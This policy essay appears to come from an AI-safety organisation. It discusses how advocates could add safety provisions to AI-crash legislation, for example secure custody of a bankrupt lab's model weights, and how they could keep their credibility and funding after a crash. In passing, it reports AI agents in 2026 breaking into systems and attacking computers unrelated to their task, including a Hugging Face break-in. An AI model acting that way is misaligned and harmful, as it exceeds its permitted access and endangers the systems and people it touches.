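After an AI crash, the first bills in Congress would probably deal with debts, bailouts and lost jobs. A safety organisation could wait for a separate bill on dangerous AI systems, or it could try to add a few safety duties to one of those first bills. To add them, it would need to know what financial reformers have already planned.

*After the AI Crash* (Ramzanali, 2026) sets out the fullest plan so far. Asad Ramzanali directs AI and technology policy at the Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator, a university group that develops economic legislation. He was previously chief of staff at the White House science office.

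### The lesson of Dodd-Frank

Ramzanali bases the argument for planning early on what followed the 2008 financial crisis. In 2010 Congress passed the Dodd-Frank Act, a long and complicated financial reform. Ramzanali acknowledges that some studies found it made the sector safer, but the largest American banks are now bigger than they were before the crisis. When Silicon Valley Bank failed in 2023, the government intervened even though the bank was not on the official list of institutions whose failure could endanger the financial system.

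In The Capitol Forum's *Transcript of Conference Call* (2026), Ramzanali blames a shortage of ready ideas. One of Dodd-Frank's main products was a council of agency heads who meet a few times a year and write a report. Bolder proposals, such as offering bank accounts at post offices, came only after the opportunity had passed. The exception was the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, which Elizabeth Warren had proposed as a law professor before the crash. In the Senate Banking Committee's *Warren Remarks at Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator Event Highlighting Economic and Financial Risks* (2026), Warren, now a senator, gives the same explanation for the bureau's success.

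This account describes one success and comes from people who hope to repeat it. Congress passed Dodd-Frank 22 months after the bank Lehman Brothers collapsed, so reformers had some time to draft. On the Capitol Forum call, the host suggested that Wall Street's influence in Washington might explain the modest result just as well as the lack of ideas. Ramzanali agreed that the two were related and that nobody can know what better preparation would have achieved.

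### Eight groups of proposals

The last column of the table is a judgement about how useful each group would be if the boom continued.

| Proposal | Main measures | Value without a crash |
|---|---|---|
| Curb risky finance | Stop suppliers buying shares in their customers; publish data-centre debts; end state and local subsidies | High for disclosure and subsidies, uncertain for the share ban |
| Prosecute fraud | Enforce existing criminal law and seek prison sentences | Depends on whether anyone has committed fraud |
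| Build a public cloud | Buy data centres from bankrupt owners | Low: few would be for sale cheaply |
| Fund public research | Replace company money for AI in medicine, weather forecasting and energy | Medium |
| Protect workers | Extend unemployment insurance; hire jobless knowledge workers; limit workplace surveillance | High for surveillance limits, low for mass hiring |
| Separate software from hardware | Bar AI developers from owning data centres, chip businesses or cloud services | Medium: might prevent a crash, but very hard to pass |
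| Regulate digital utilities | Set rules for AI models, cloud computing and chips, and create an agency to enforce them | High |
| Ban surveillance-based business | Outlaw advertising, prices and wages tailored with personal data | High |

The case for acting early is clearest for disclosure. Meta's $27 billion data centre in Louisiana belongs to a separate company that borrowed the money, so the debt does not appear in Meta's accounts. Ramzanali cites an estimate that technology companies have at least $120 billion of such debt. This information can help lenders avoid bad loans only if they get it before the crash. Ending subsidies would also save money now. In Missouri, a data centre that creates ten jobs and invests $25 million pays no state or local sales tax.

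The public cloud, by contrast, depends on bankruptcies. Ramzanali expects neoclouds and companies that own a single data centre to fail first, and proposes that government research laboratories buy their buildings and chips for researchers to use.

Separating software from hardware would copy the Glass-Steagall Act of 1933, which split ordinary banks from investment banks. Nvidia would have to sell its stakes in AI companies, and Google's parent would have to sell its cloud and chip businesses. Ramzanali argues that a cloud company with no stake in a lab would think harder before building for it. But the measure could reduce safety, because a lab without a rich parent or supplier to fund it is more likely to run out of money and sell its models.

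Ramzanali concedes that Congress could enact all of this before a crash, and that doing so might help prevent one, but Congress lacks the political will.

### What the agenda leaves out

Nothing in the eight groups would require a lab to test a model for dangerous abilities, report an incident or protect its weights. Ramzanali chose to cover only the economic consequences of overinvestment, and lists terrorism with AI-designed biological weapons among other crises that deserve their own plans. The proposed agency would handle privacy, competition and transparency. The provisions closest to a safety measure would require cloud companies to check who their customers are and accept limits on foreign ownership.

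One proposal could hinder safety efforts. Ramzanali wants developers of large AI models to serve all customers on equal terms, and gives the example of Anthropic cutting off a company that sold a competing coding tool. But a lab may need to refuse a customer who is using its model to attack computer networks, or to limit a risky model to a few vetted users. An equal-terms rule would need an exception for these cases, and someone outside the labs would need to check that they don't use it against competitors.

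Remmelt Ellen, who bet on an AI crash in 2025, proposes a shorter list of measures for the same moment: limits on compute, rules against scraping data, protection for workers, and product liability. A compute limit would address dangerous models most directly. Few labs could afford to reach it just after a crash, so they might fight it less, and it would start to matter when investment returned. Liability rules would need to require labs to carry insurance, since the insurer would still exist after a lab had closed. Data rules would be less targeted, because they would raise costs as much for a translation model as for a model that can write malware.

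Ellen expects the public to dismiss warnings about superhuman AI after a crash, so a drafter should rely on past incidents, such as the break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026. A legislator who thinks superintelligence is a fantasy can still vote for a rule on who may buy a model that helps people hack hospitals.

### The response in Congress

In Hendrix's interview *What to Do If the AI Bubble Bursts* (2026), Ramzanali reported many calls from House and Senate staff. Ten days later, Warren presented her own list of reforms at a Vanderbilt event. Her list also includes a digital regulator, which would enforce antitrust, consumer protection and privacy law but have no duties on model safety. AIMA's *U.S. Senate Introduces AI Bubble Transparency Act* (2026) reports that Warren and Senator Richard Blumenthal introduced a bill in June that would require a Treasury research office to collect data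 on how much banks, insurers and funds have at stake in AI.

In late October, Representatives Maxine Waters and Greg Casar introduced a resolution, *Expressing the sense of the House of Representatives that Congress must refuse* (Casar, 2026), that would have the House oppose any bailout of insolvent AI companies and affirm that they should go through ordinary bankruptcy. Such a resolution has no legal force, but its sponsors' party will control the House from January. Schiff (2026) made the same promise from the Senate in November, in *No AI company is too big to fail*.

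A promise of no bailouts removes the easiest way to impose safety conditions, because a company that needs public money will accept almost any terms. Ramzanali also opposes bailouts, but wants any aid to companies to bring a public benefit, such as a government shareholding. Ramzanali expects that aid could come in less obvious forms, including tax breaks and overpriced government contracts. Safety organisations should therefore write conditions that fit a contract or a loan guarantee as well as an open bailout.

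### A new regulator and public data centres

If Congress creates a digital regulator, safety could become a fourth area of its work. The bill would have to give the regulator specific powers, such as requiring tests before release and receiving incident reports. According to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026), Republicans John Thune and Ted Cruz and Democrat Amy Klobuchar were working on a bill in September that would require developers to design their products to prevent catastrophes. Its strongest power would let the government block the release of some unsafe models, though companies could appeal to a federal court. A crash bill could give the new agency the same powers.

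An agency set up to police markets might hire lawyers and economists and treat model safety as a side issue. A separate safety office with its own budget and technical staff would reduce that risk, though it could duplicate the work of the existing testing institute at the Commerce Department. Drafters could instead move the institute into the new agency.

Public data centres need conditions because their users could use them to train very capable models. Suppose the government buys a 100-megawatt centre. At 1.4 kilowatts per chip, including cooling, it could run about 70,000 of Nvidia's H100s, a chip from 2022. If each performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations (single steps of arithmetic) a second, the centre would take about 41 days to perform 10^26, the amount of training above which California's law applies. Congress could require the operator to check users' identities, reserve some chips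 for outside evaluators, and report any training run above a tenth of that amount, a limit most researchers would never come near.

### Model weights in a bankruptcy

A bankrupt lab's model weights would probably be among its most valuable property. American bankruptcy law is meant mainly to repay creditors. A judge can approve a sale after notifying the parties and holding a hearing, and usually accepts the bid that brings creditors the most. A federal committee can review foreign buyers on security grounds, but no law requires the judge to consider whether an American buyer can protect a dangerous model from theft.

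Model weights are also harder to control than a factory. The cloud company that hosted the lab may have copies, and bidders will want to examine the model before they pay. If nobody wants to buy the model, the trustee managing the bankrupt company can abandon it as property that costs more to keep than it would bring in.

Legislators and courts have dealt with similar problems before. In 2000 a failed online toy shop, Toysmart, tried to sell its customers' personal data despite promising not to. Congress responded in 2005 with a rule that can require an independent privacy ombudsman to review such a sale. When the genetic testing company 23andMe went bankrupt in 2025, the court appointed an ombudsman to examine the sale of data on about 15 million people. In a 1986 case about contaminated oil, the Supreme Court ruled that a bankruptcy trustee may not abandon property in violation of state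 laws that protect the public from an identified hazard.

A rule for weights could create an independent examiner modeled on the ombudsman. Before any sale, the examiner would list the known copies and report to the judge on each bidder's security. Bidders could test the model through an online connection without downloading it. The lab's security staff would be among the first paid from the remaining money. Ten engineers at $400,000 a year would cost $1 million over a three-month sale, which is little compared with the cost of training a leading model. If no bidder could protect the weights, a government laboratory would store them or the trustee would destroy them. The examiner would need a short deadline, perhaps three weeks, because a model loses value whenever a competitor releases a better one.

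Casar wants AI bankruptcies to promote competition, support workers and consumers, put pension funds first, and avoid concentrating market power. The no-bailout resolution could add secure custody of dangerous models to this list. This would also balance the last aim, which favours small buyers over companies such as Microsoft, since small buyers are the most likely to fall outside current safety law.

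### Legal thresholds in a bust

Congress can weaken safety rules that apply only above a size threshold by raising the threshold, as it did before Silicon Valley Bank failed. Dodd-Frank imposed stricter supervision on banks with at least $50 billion in assets, but in 2018 Congress raised the main threshold to $250 billion. Silicon Valley Bank had about $209 billion at the end of 2022, a few months before it failed, so the strictest rules did not apply to it.

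AI laws use two kinds of threshold, the compute used to train a model and the size of the company.

| Law | Compute threshold | Company threshold | Weak point in a bust |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | More than 10^26 operations | Heaviest duties above $500 million in revenue the previous year, including affiliates | Revenue falls, or a small firm buys the model |
| New York's RAISE Act, as amended, from January 2027 | More than 10^26 operations | Main duties above $500 million in revenue | Much the same as California's |
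| EU AI Act | More than 10^25 operations brings extra duties for models with "systemic risk" | None | A buyer may not offer the model in Europe |

The largest labs would stay above the revenue threshold in almost any crash. OpenAI would have to lose 99% of its late-2026 sales to fall below it. Smaller labs and firms that buy a failed lab's models are more likely to go uncovered.

Compute thresholds don't depend on a company's fortunes, but they go out of date as better algorithms produce the same abilities with less training compute. At the pace Whitfill and colleagues estimate, the same abilities would need only a tenth of the compute in under two years. If a crash froze the compute available for experiments, that reduction would take about seven years by their formula with *β* set to 1. A compute threshold would therefore probably stay useful for longer in a crash than in a boom.

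Federal law could remove the state protections. A December 2025 executive order directed the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court, but only Congress or the courts can displace them. According to Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*, the June 2026 House draft would have required large developers to address and disclose catastrophic risks, and barred states for three years from enforcing laws "targeting the development of AI models". The Senate negotiators also planned to override state laws, but neither draft had passed by the election. If Congress passed a three-year override in early 2027, it would last into 2030. If a crash came in those years, a small buyer might not count as a large developer under the federal law, and California could not enforce its own protections against that buyer.

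### When a small firm buys a large model

Suppose a lab with revenue of $900 million in 2026 goes bankrupt in spring 2027. It trained its best model with 3 × 10^26 operations. The buyer is a software company with 30 employees and $40 million in revenue.

If the company buys only the weights, SB 53 may not apply to it. The law covers a developer that has itself used more than 10^26 computing operations to train a model, or has started such a training run. The buyer has done neither, and fine-tuning the model with 10^24 operations would leave the buyer's own total far below the threshold. A court might read the law more broadly, but the buyer would have a good argument based on the text.

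If the buyer acquires the whole lab, the heaviest duties continue at least until the end of 2027, because the lab trained the model and its 2026 revenue keeps it in the highest category until then. If the lab's sales fall to $150 million in 2027, adding the buyer's $40 million brings the total to $190 million, which is below the revenue threshold. The heaviest duties, including the duty to publish and follow a safety plan, would then end on 1 January 2028. The lab would still have to report serious incidents, but the law's civil penalties apply only to developers above the threshold. If Microsoft had bought the lab instead, Microsoft's revenue would have counted and every duty would have continued.

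The model is 30 times over the EU AI Act's threshold, whoever owns it. If the buyer sold it in Europe under its own name, it would probably have to test the model for serious risks and protect it from theft. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide sales or €15 million, whichever is higher, so even a small company could not ignore it. But the buyer could avoid these requirements by serving only American customers.

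The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in 2025 partly solved this problem. It had no revenue threshold and covered developers that had spent more than $100 million on training compute. If a developer transferred all its rights in a model, the new owner took on the developer's duties. This would have covered the software company, though a seller could have avoided the clause by keeping some of the rights. A crash bill could go further by making anyone who acquires the weights of a covered model take on its developer's duties that day, whatever their revenue, until the regulator releases them. The release matters because a model that seemed dangerous in 2027 may be ordinary by 2030.

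Creditors would pay for much of this. If the duties cost $3 million a year for three years, a sensible bidder would offer about $9 million less for the model, so creditors would probably oppose the clause. If the duties were too expensive, the only bidders left might be the largest technology companies. To help smaller buyers, the bill could let them meet their security duties by keeping the weights with an approved cloud company.

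### The risk of overloading the bill

Financial reformers have good reason to be wary of adding safety provisions to their bill. Suppose the bill has a 40% chance of passing, and the provisions reduce this to 36%. The reformers lose a tenth of what they expected to gain, so the addition is worthwhile for them only if they value it at more than a ninth of the original bill. A safety organisation with little interest in financial reform will tend to underestimate this loss because it falls on the reformers.

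Additions can also win votes. On 29 September 2008 the House rejected the bank rescue by 228 votes to 205. The Senate then added tax breaks and a bill that required health insurers to treat mental illness on the same terms as physical illness, and on 3 October the House approved the package by 263 to 171. Falling share prices also changed minds, so the additions were not the only cause. The mental health bill was a good candidate to add because both parties had worked on it for years and each chamber had already passed a version.

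Safety provisions in a crash bill would not start with bipartisan support. The House Financial Services Committee Democrats' *Ranking Member Maxine Waters and Congressional Progressive Caucus Chair Greg Casar Lead* (2026) names 13 sponsors of the no-bailout resolution, all Democrats. Republican senator Marsha Blackburn spoke at the same Vanderbilt event as Warren, but she used her speech to promote a separate draft law that would create a single federal rulebook for AI, according to Vanderbilt Law School's *Elizabeth Warren, Marsha Blackburn Headline VPA Bipartisan Event*. In a June statement from the Senate Banking Committee (2026), Warren linked the two subjects by asking the Treasury secretary to testify about both the risk of a crash and the government's lenient treatment of AI companies on safety.

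The main safety proposals of 2026 had sponsors from both parties. Moving them into a Democratic financial bill could drive away their Republican supporters and lead President Trump to veto them. The duty to prevent catastrophes and the power to block a release should therefore stay in a separate bill as long as members of both parties are negotiating one.

The rules on weights fit crash legislation better, because they would apply mainly when a lab failed and would add no costs for healthy companies. They could also pass alone as a short amendment to the bankruptcy code, which would go through the judiciary committees and avoid the fight over financial reform. Republicans who worry about China have a reason to support it, since a buyer with poor security would be an easy target for foreign spies. An organisation could give the same text to members of both parties now, and ask the sponsors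 of any crash bill to include it if the amendment has not passed by then.

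## Keeping credibility if AI is called a bubble

A safety organisation that takes a bill to Congress after a crash will first have to persuade legislators that it is still worth listening to. Many people in AI safety earned their credibility by predicting fast AI progress before most others did. If AI shares collapse, some legislators will conclude that those predictions were wrong, whatever AI systems can do by then.

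### How a crash would damage the policy debate

Anton Leicht, the Carnegie fellow who later predicted an opening for AI policy in 2027, described this danger in *Bubble Politics* after OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025. He expected AI to change the world soon but still thought a bubble could burst, because investors can't buy AI progress itself. They buy chips, data centres and companies, and some of these investments can succeed only if others fail. The United Arab Emirates, for example, wants to run AI models for customers worldwide, while many other countries plan their own data centres so they won't need foreign ones. Once investors can see which plan is winning, they will sell their investments in the other. Falling prices could then make politicians less willing to support the industry, which would frighten more investors.

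One of the four policy consequences Leicht expects is that the people who have argued most effectively for taking AI seriously would lose credibility. They have usually shown officials the most impressive test results and the largest investment figures, and officials keep their memos and meeting notes.

Policies that promote AI would suffer too. Governments have sped up permits and offered subsidies on the promise of growth. The environmental groups, unions and copyright holders who opposed these policies would say the crash proved them right.

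Laws to reduce catastrophic risks would lose support, because the case for them usually depends on rapid AI progress. Leicht thought that neither political side championed these laws even during the boom, since the right disliked regulation and the left doubted that AI would become so powerful.

Populist attacks on AI would also become more attractive, because politicians could dismiss experts who had apparently been wrong.

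Some of this looked different by late 2026. According to YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*, 61% of American liberals worry about this, up from 42% in 2023, while the figure for conservatives has barely moved, from 45% to 44%. Safety laws therefore have more support on the left than Leicht saw, though the widening gap makes a bipartisan bill harder to pass. Populist restrictions also came before any crash, as the November votes on data centres showed.

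### Three claims that critics may merge

After a crash, a critic who says AI was a bubble could mean that AI companies were overvalued, that AI will stop improving, or that AI is not dangerous, and each of these claims needs different evidence.

| Claim | Evidence that would support it | What a fall in share prices adds |
|---|---|---|
| AI companies are overvalued | Revenue stays too low to repay what they have spent | A good deal, though prices also fall when interest rates rise |
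| AI will stop improving | Time horizons flatten at several labs for more than a year | A little: investors may have noticed weak models, and less money slows later progress |
| AI is not dangerous | Safeguards hold against determined attackers, and outside evaluators find no dangerous abilities | Almost nothing |

People combine these views in different ways. David Karpf, who questioned whether the industry should police itself, expects the financial bubble to pop and rejects the idea that superintelligent AI will kill everyone. He still wants to slow the industry down because of the damage that the rush to build could do (Karpf, 2026, *The A.I. Industry will never rein itself in*).

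Others merge claims about failed forecasts with claims about AI safeguards. R Street Institute's September 2026 op-ed *Is AI doomsday another bust?* opens with failed doomsday predictions, such as the Mayan calendar supposedly setting the end of the world for 2012, and then argues that AI companies should regulate themselves. A missed date is a good reason to trust a forecaster less, but it is hardly evidence about a lab's safeguards.

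Safety advocates would make the opposite mistake if they insisted that a crash meant nothing. Suppose an organisation thinks there is a 10% chance that AI progress will stall within two years, and that AI shares would halve in 70% of cases with a stall and 25% of cases without one. If the shares halve, the organisation should raise its estimate of the chance of a stall to 0.07/(0.07 + 0.225), or about 24%, which means a stall would still be unlikely.

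Even a stall would leave today's models in use, including any that could repeat the break-in at Hugging Face.

### The warnings of September 2026

In September 2026, warnings about AI reached an unusually large audience while share prices were still high. On 8 September, Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had spent three years at OpenAI and Anthropic, announced on X that he was leaving Anthropic. He accused both companies of gambling with people's lives in a race to build superintelligence. Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026) reports that his posts reached more than 100 million people overnight and that he denied they were a "marketing stunt". *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Evan Hubinger, Anthropic's alignment science lead, publicly agreed with him and added that the company had no plan yet. Four days after the posts,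 Dario Amodei published the essay that called for pacing.

That essay is a good example of how to change position in public. Amodei, who in 2023 had seen little sense in slowing AI down, explained which developments had since changed the argument.

But the essay's warning about a swarm of agents taking over the internet gives a timeframe of 6 to 12 months, which ends between March and September 2027. Amodei called this a worry about what agents could do, but if nothing happens by then, critics will probably remember only the date.

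Public attention rose quickly. *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?* (Johnston, 2026) cites Blue Rose Research polling which suggests that AI's importance to the public rose more in one week than in the whole previous year. *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (Quinnipiac University Poll, 2026), released on 30 September, found that 73% of Americans were very or somewhat concerned that AI could threaten human survival, and that 86% wanted AI companies to meet independent safety standards even if this slowed development. In early October, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reported that 64% held this view, and that about eight in ten thought it very or extremely important for the government to keep AI under human control.

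These polls cannot show how much of the concern was due to Coxon or Amodei, because the labs had disclosed several break-ins by their models that summer. Concern also differed by party. In YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026), 53% of Democrats rated the risks of AI as very serious, compared with 29% of Republicans.

### The backlash

Opponents of regulation responded within days, even though the market was not falling. Johnston, writing for the newsletter Model Republic, used keyword searches and AI tools to collect more than 10,000 posts from X and identify dozens of accounts that attacked people who warn about AI. He sorted the posts into nine lines of attack. Some accounts called effective altruism a "doomer cult" or tied AI safety to the "woke left". Others criticised the evaluation group METR, or argued that existing liability law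 made regulation unnecessary. All nine had appeared before Coxon resigned, and rose sharply afterwards.

Many of the busiest accounts had links to the AI industry or the White House. They included the industry-backed political group Leading the Future and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz. President Trump called fears of an AI takeover a hoax. But some prolific critics had no known industry ties, and a few on the left dismissed the fears as industry hype.

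Johnston's evidence that industry figures helped spread the attacks is fairly strong. The evidence that they coordinated is weaker, because many people reacting separately to the same news would also produce a sudden rise. Johnston chose the accounts because they promoted these arguments, so the sample cannot show how common the arguments were on X, let alone among voters. Keyword searches also miss posts with unexpected wording, and AI tools can misread sarcasm.

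None of the four arguments above depends on share prices. These critics already have an audience, and a crash would give them one more argument.

### Did the labs warn because they needed money?

*Silicon Valley discovered that AI is dangerous* (Kahan, 2026), a Hebrew commentary on the Israeli news site ynet, makes a more damaging charge about timing. Kahan accepts that the dangers are real but argues that the industry's leaders discovered them exactly when their money ran out. By Kahan's account, the labs were burning cash, investors were pressing them, and freely available models threatened their business. Slower development and stricter rules would help with all three problems and hinder competitors.

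The financial evidence is mixed. In mid-September, Karpf noted that Anthropic had made a profit for two quarters in a row and was telling investors about a possible market of $30 trillion. Its record share sale two months later also suggests that it was not desperate for money. But it did need outside funding. Karpf thinks the people warning about AI are sincere, but suspects that their warnings also help a company about to sell shares, because a technology that might end the world sounds like a very powerful product.

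Outsiders cannot determine Amodei's motives, and a safety organisation doesn't need to. If it relies mainly on lab leaders' statements, it will share in any loss of trust in them. Even before the sell-offs, 74% of Americans said in a Quinnipiac University poll that they had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies. Because METR had no shares to sell, its investigation of the Hugging Face break-in is a better source to cite.

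### What polls show about falling markets

There is little direct evidence on whether a market fall changes public concern about AI. *Americans Increasingly Alarmed About Tech Industry's Looming AI Bubble* (Wilkins, 2026) reports a June survey by the news platform Haystack News in which 55% of more than 4,100 respondents were "very concerned" about an AI bubble. A news platform's respondents are unlikely to be typical of the country. Fear of losing money could also grow without fear of dangerous AI, or the reverse.

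Quinnipiac's polls provide indirect evidence of whether share prices affect public opinion of AI. In September, 53% of Americans expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives, little changed from March. Between the two polls, a sell-off in late June erased nearly $1 trillion of market value. Share prices may not affect public opinion much, or the summer's break-ins may have raised concern by about as much as the sell-off lowered it. The June losses were also short-lived, and both polls came before the much larger falls of November.

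A safety organisation could test the question by asking 2,000 people how concerned they are that AI threatens human survival, after showing a random half of them a short news report about the November sell-off. If around 73% are concerned in each half, a gap of up to four percentage points between the halves could easily be due to chance, but a larger one would suggest that the news affects concern. The experiment would probably understate the effect of a real crash, since reading about losses is much milder than finding them in a pension statement.

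### Speak early, stay silent or reconsider

Some people in AI safety favor saying publicly during the boom that AI shares could crash, because the same statement would sound like an excuse after a crash. They are also wary of hyping what AI will do in the next year or so, because the case for safety would then seem to depend on those predictions. They think even a halving of AI share prices might delay very powerful AI by only a couple of years, which would barely change how much effort AI safety deserves.

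Leicht thinks it is too late for that. People were already talking about a bubble when *Bubble Politics* appeared, and sceptics were treating each qualification as a sign that the believers were backing down. OpenAI's Sam Altman had suggested that there was a bubble, and in Leicht's view officials saw through the attempt to look cautious. Leicht therefore advises people known for aggressive forecasts to do nothing if a crash comes, and to reappear once interest in AI recovers. An advocate may be right that the forecast concerned AI models and not share prices, but repeating this in public only reminds listeners of the forecast.

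Critics within effective altruism want safety advocates to ask, preferably before a crash, whether they were wrong about AI itself. They warn against reinterpreting an old prediction until it looks correct, and against moving the predicted date back by a year every year. In late 2025 some of them also doubted that AI had much commercial value. That was a poor forecast, given how fast Anthropic's revenue grew in 2026, but their advice to check one's predictions is sound. A common reply is that even a 10% chance of transformative AI in the near future would justify the field's work. That is reasonable, but someone who argues this way after a crash should have been saying 10% before it.

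Speaking out before a crash is compatible with staying silent after it. The disagreement is about whether a warning still helps once people are already talking about a bubble. Investment was still holding up in early December 2026, so a statement made then would be late, but not too late. An organisation could make it once, in a routine publication such as an annual report, where journalists can find it later but sceptics are unlikely to treat it as a retreat.

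Silence is harder to combine with reconsidering forecasts, because people will keep relying on an old forecast if nobody tells them it has changed. Advocates who stay silent would also miss the chance to influence policy, since Congress might write its first bills about bankrupt labs in the same months when Leicht wants advocates out of sight. The best solution is probably for different people to follow different advice.

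| Who | Before a crash | In the first months after it |
|---|---|---|
| Advocates known for bold forecasts | Say once that a crash is possible | Avoid interviews, but answer officials who call |
| Forecasters and research groups | Publish what would change their forecasts | Check those conditions and publish the result |
| Evaluators | Report test results on a fixed schedule | Keep to the schedule |
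| Groups with a bill ready | Base the bill on past incidents | Talk about the bill and leave forecasts alone |

Recent history offers some support for waiting. In 2025 officials were asking whether GPT-5 had flopped, but 13 months after its release Coxon's posts reached 100 million people. Share prices had risen in the meantime, though, and attention might take much longer to return after a crash. Leicht sees one possible benefit in a crash, which is that officials might stop judging AI by the products on sale, since these are a poor guide to the models labs use internally.

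### Auditing past claims

An organisation can start by collecting what it has said over the past three years, including testimony, briefings for officials and fundraising letters. At ten minutes each, 200 statements take about 33 hours, so one person can review them in a week. The reviewer should ask whether each statement would look wrong if AI shares halved, a predicted date passed without incident, or the next model disappointed. Someone from outside the organisation should check a sample, because authors tend to think they wrote down caveats that they only had in mind.

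Statements that use a lab's valuation to show that AI matters are the easiest to fix. A test result or an incident is usually better evidence. The organisation should keep old pages online with a dated correction, because a critic who finds an unannounced edit can accuse it of hiding something.

Statements with dates are harder. Coxon warned that "by the end of next year things could be out of control already", and the R Street Institute op-ed quotes this directly after its list of failed doomsday predictions. The word "could" did not protect him. The sentence has a deadline at the end of 2027 but doesn't specify what would be out of control, so if 2027 is uneventful, nothing in the warning will seem to have been right. An organisation that wanted to make the same point could write:

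> In the summer of 2026, AI agents attacked computer systems unrelated to their task. More capable agents could do far more damage, perhaps as early as 2027, and the labs do not yet know how to rule this out.

The repaired version starts with something that has already happened. It keeps the date as the early end of a range, so an uneventful 2027 would not refute it. All of it would still apply after a market crash if AI progress continued, and if progress stalled, only the date would look too early.

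The organisation should also publish what would change its mind. It could promise to move its forecast for agents that can do a month's work two years later if the longest time horizon at each of three labs grew less than 1.8-fold in a year. It could also state how much a halving of AI shares would change the forecast, which should be only a little. These conditions have to be specific enough for an opponent to check. In November, Amodei wrote that Anthropic would stop building AI if it came to believe that nobody could do so safely. That is a serious commitment, but outsiders can hold the company to it only if they know what finding would trigger it.

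### The day of a crash

A short statement, ready in advance, keeps staff from improvising. It should be for people who ask, since an unprompted press release would draw attention to old forecasts. For an organisation that supports the rules on bankrupt labs' models, it might read:

> Many families have lost savings, and nobody knows how far prices will fall. AI systems already in use can still help criminals break into hospitals and power companies. A lab running out of money may lay off the people who prevent this. Congress should make sure a bankrupt lab's models are secure before anyone can buy them.

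The statement makes no prediction about AI progress and doesn't defend the organisation's record. The organisation should also have a second version ready in case weak models cause the crash. There it would have to admit that progress may be slowing, because reporters will have read the same test results.

The best person to deliver the statement is probably someone who has never forecast superintelligence, such as a security engineer who has investigated an AI-assisted attack. In a September Quinnipiac poll, 52% of Americans said they worried more about people using AI to do harm, while 33% worried more about AI agents acting on their own. Misuse is therefore a good topic to start with, and describing it doesn't require a forecast. Anyone who owns AI shares should leave the interviews to a colleague or disclose the shares at the start.

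A committee may still ask to hear from the organisation's director, even if the director made its boldest predictions. The director should state the original forecast, what has happened since and the current forecast. Explaining at length why the original was nearly right would damage the organisation's credibility more than the error did.

### When caution costs too much

An organisation that fears embarrassment can easily make its warnings too vague. Its lawyers might turn the repaired warning into "some experts believe that future AI systems could, under certain conditions, present challenges for existing safeguards". No event could prove this wrong, and no legislator would treat it as urgent. Coxon's posts would probably not have reached 100 million people if they had been worded this way.

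Suppose a blunt warning gains three units of useful attention if the boom continues and loses four units of credibility in a crash. A careful warning like the repaired one gains two and loses one. The lawyers' version gains half a unit and loses nothing. If *b* is the chance of a continued boom, the blunt warning is worth 3*b* − 4(1 − *b*) and the careful one 2*b* − (1 − *b*). The two are equal when *b* is 75%, which is also the earlier rough estimate, so on these numbers bluntness is defensible for someone optimistic about the boom. The lawyers' version is best only if the chance of a boom is below 40%.

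The comparison leaves out honesty. An advocate who believes disaster is likely by 2027 would mislead people by dropping the date to protect their reputation. The best solution is usually to give a probability. Someone who sees a 30% chance should say 30%, and accept that some critics will call it a failed prediction if nothing happens. One of Coxon's colleagues put the chance that AI kills everyone within the next decade above 10%. R Street's op-ed quoted that estimate too, but an uneventful 2027 would do little to discredit it.

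## Protecting safety funding from a fall in AI wealth

An organisation that handles a crash well will still have to pay its staff the following year. Much of the money for AI safety comes from people who made fortunes in technology, and a growing part of it depends on the value of AI labs. When share prices fall, these donors have less to give, and many put off new pledges until they know how far prices will drop. Some of the fall in giving is automatic, because American private foundations generally have to pay out about 5% of their assets each year, and those that treat this minimum as a target give less as soon as their assets shrink.

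### The main funders

The *AI safety funder bulletin*, an online digest for grant seekers, estimates how much each funder gives to AI safety. The table lists the six largest funders by expected giving in 2026.

| Funder | 2025 | Expected in 2026 | Link to AI wealth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $400 million | $1 billion | Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna's Facebook fortune; the couple also invested early in Anthropic |
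| Longview Philanthropy | $60 million | $350 million | Advises many wealthy donors |
| OpenAI Foundation | None | $250 million | Owns about a quarter of OpenAI |
| Macroscopic | $30 million | $100 million | Early investor in Anthropic |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35 million | $30 million | Jaan Tallinn, who led Anthropic's first large funding round |
| Schmidt Sciences | $10 million | $20 million | Former Google chief Eric Schmidt, also an early Anthropic investor |

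Coefficient Giving, known as Open Philanthropy until November 2025, supplied nearly three quarters of the 2025 total. Its share of the 2026 total would be a little over half. These figures are rough because some grants appear under two funders and the Longview estimate doubles the amount for the first half of the year. The $1 billion for Coefficient is probably too high. Smith (2026), in *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*, reports that Coefficient was on track to give away $2 billion in 2026 across all causes. About half was for GiveWell's global health charities, and the rest also had to pay for animal welfare and other causes.

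Moskovitz and Tuna give mainly through their foundation, Good Ventures, which had $7.94 billion in assets in June 2024 according to ProPublica's *Good Ventures Foundation*. Facebook's parent company, Meta, is one of the largest builders of AI data centres, so even the older part of their fortune would lose value in an AI crash. In early 2025 the couple moved their Anthropic shares, now worth billions, to a nonprofit so that they would not profit personally, according to a New York Times article excerpted in Jacobine (2026), *One of Anthropic’s Biggest I.P.O. Winners Feels a Bit Uneasy*. Their spokesman declined to name the nonprofit. The value of any shares it still holds will rise and fall with Anthropic's.

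Coefficient has taken two steps away from this dependence. Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* reports that it directed more than $200 million that year from donors other than Good Ventures, more than double the previous year's total. Since October 2026, its standard practice has also been to give any shares it receives from investing in AI and biosecurity companies to a malaria charity. Against Malaria Foundation's *Coefficient Giving commits future equity from its AI and biosecurity investments* (2026) explains that this should keep Coefficient's work on AI policy independent. The rule covers companies that Coefficient invests in, so it does not determine what happens to the couple's older Anthropic stake.

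### Anthropic's promised shares

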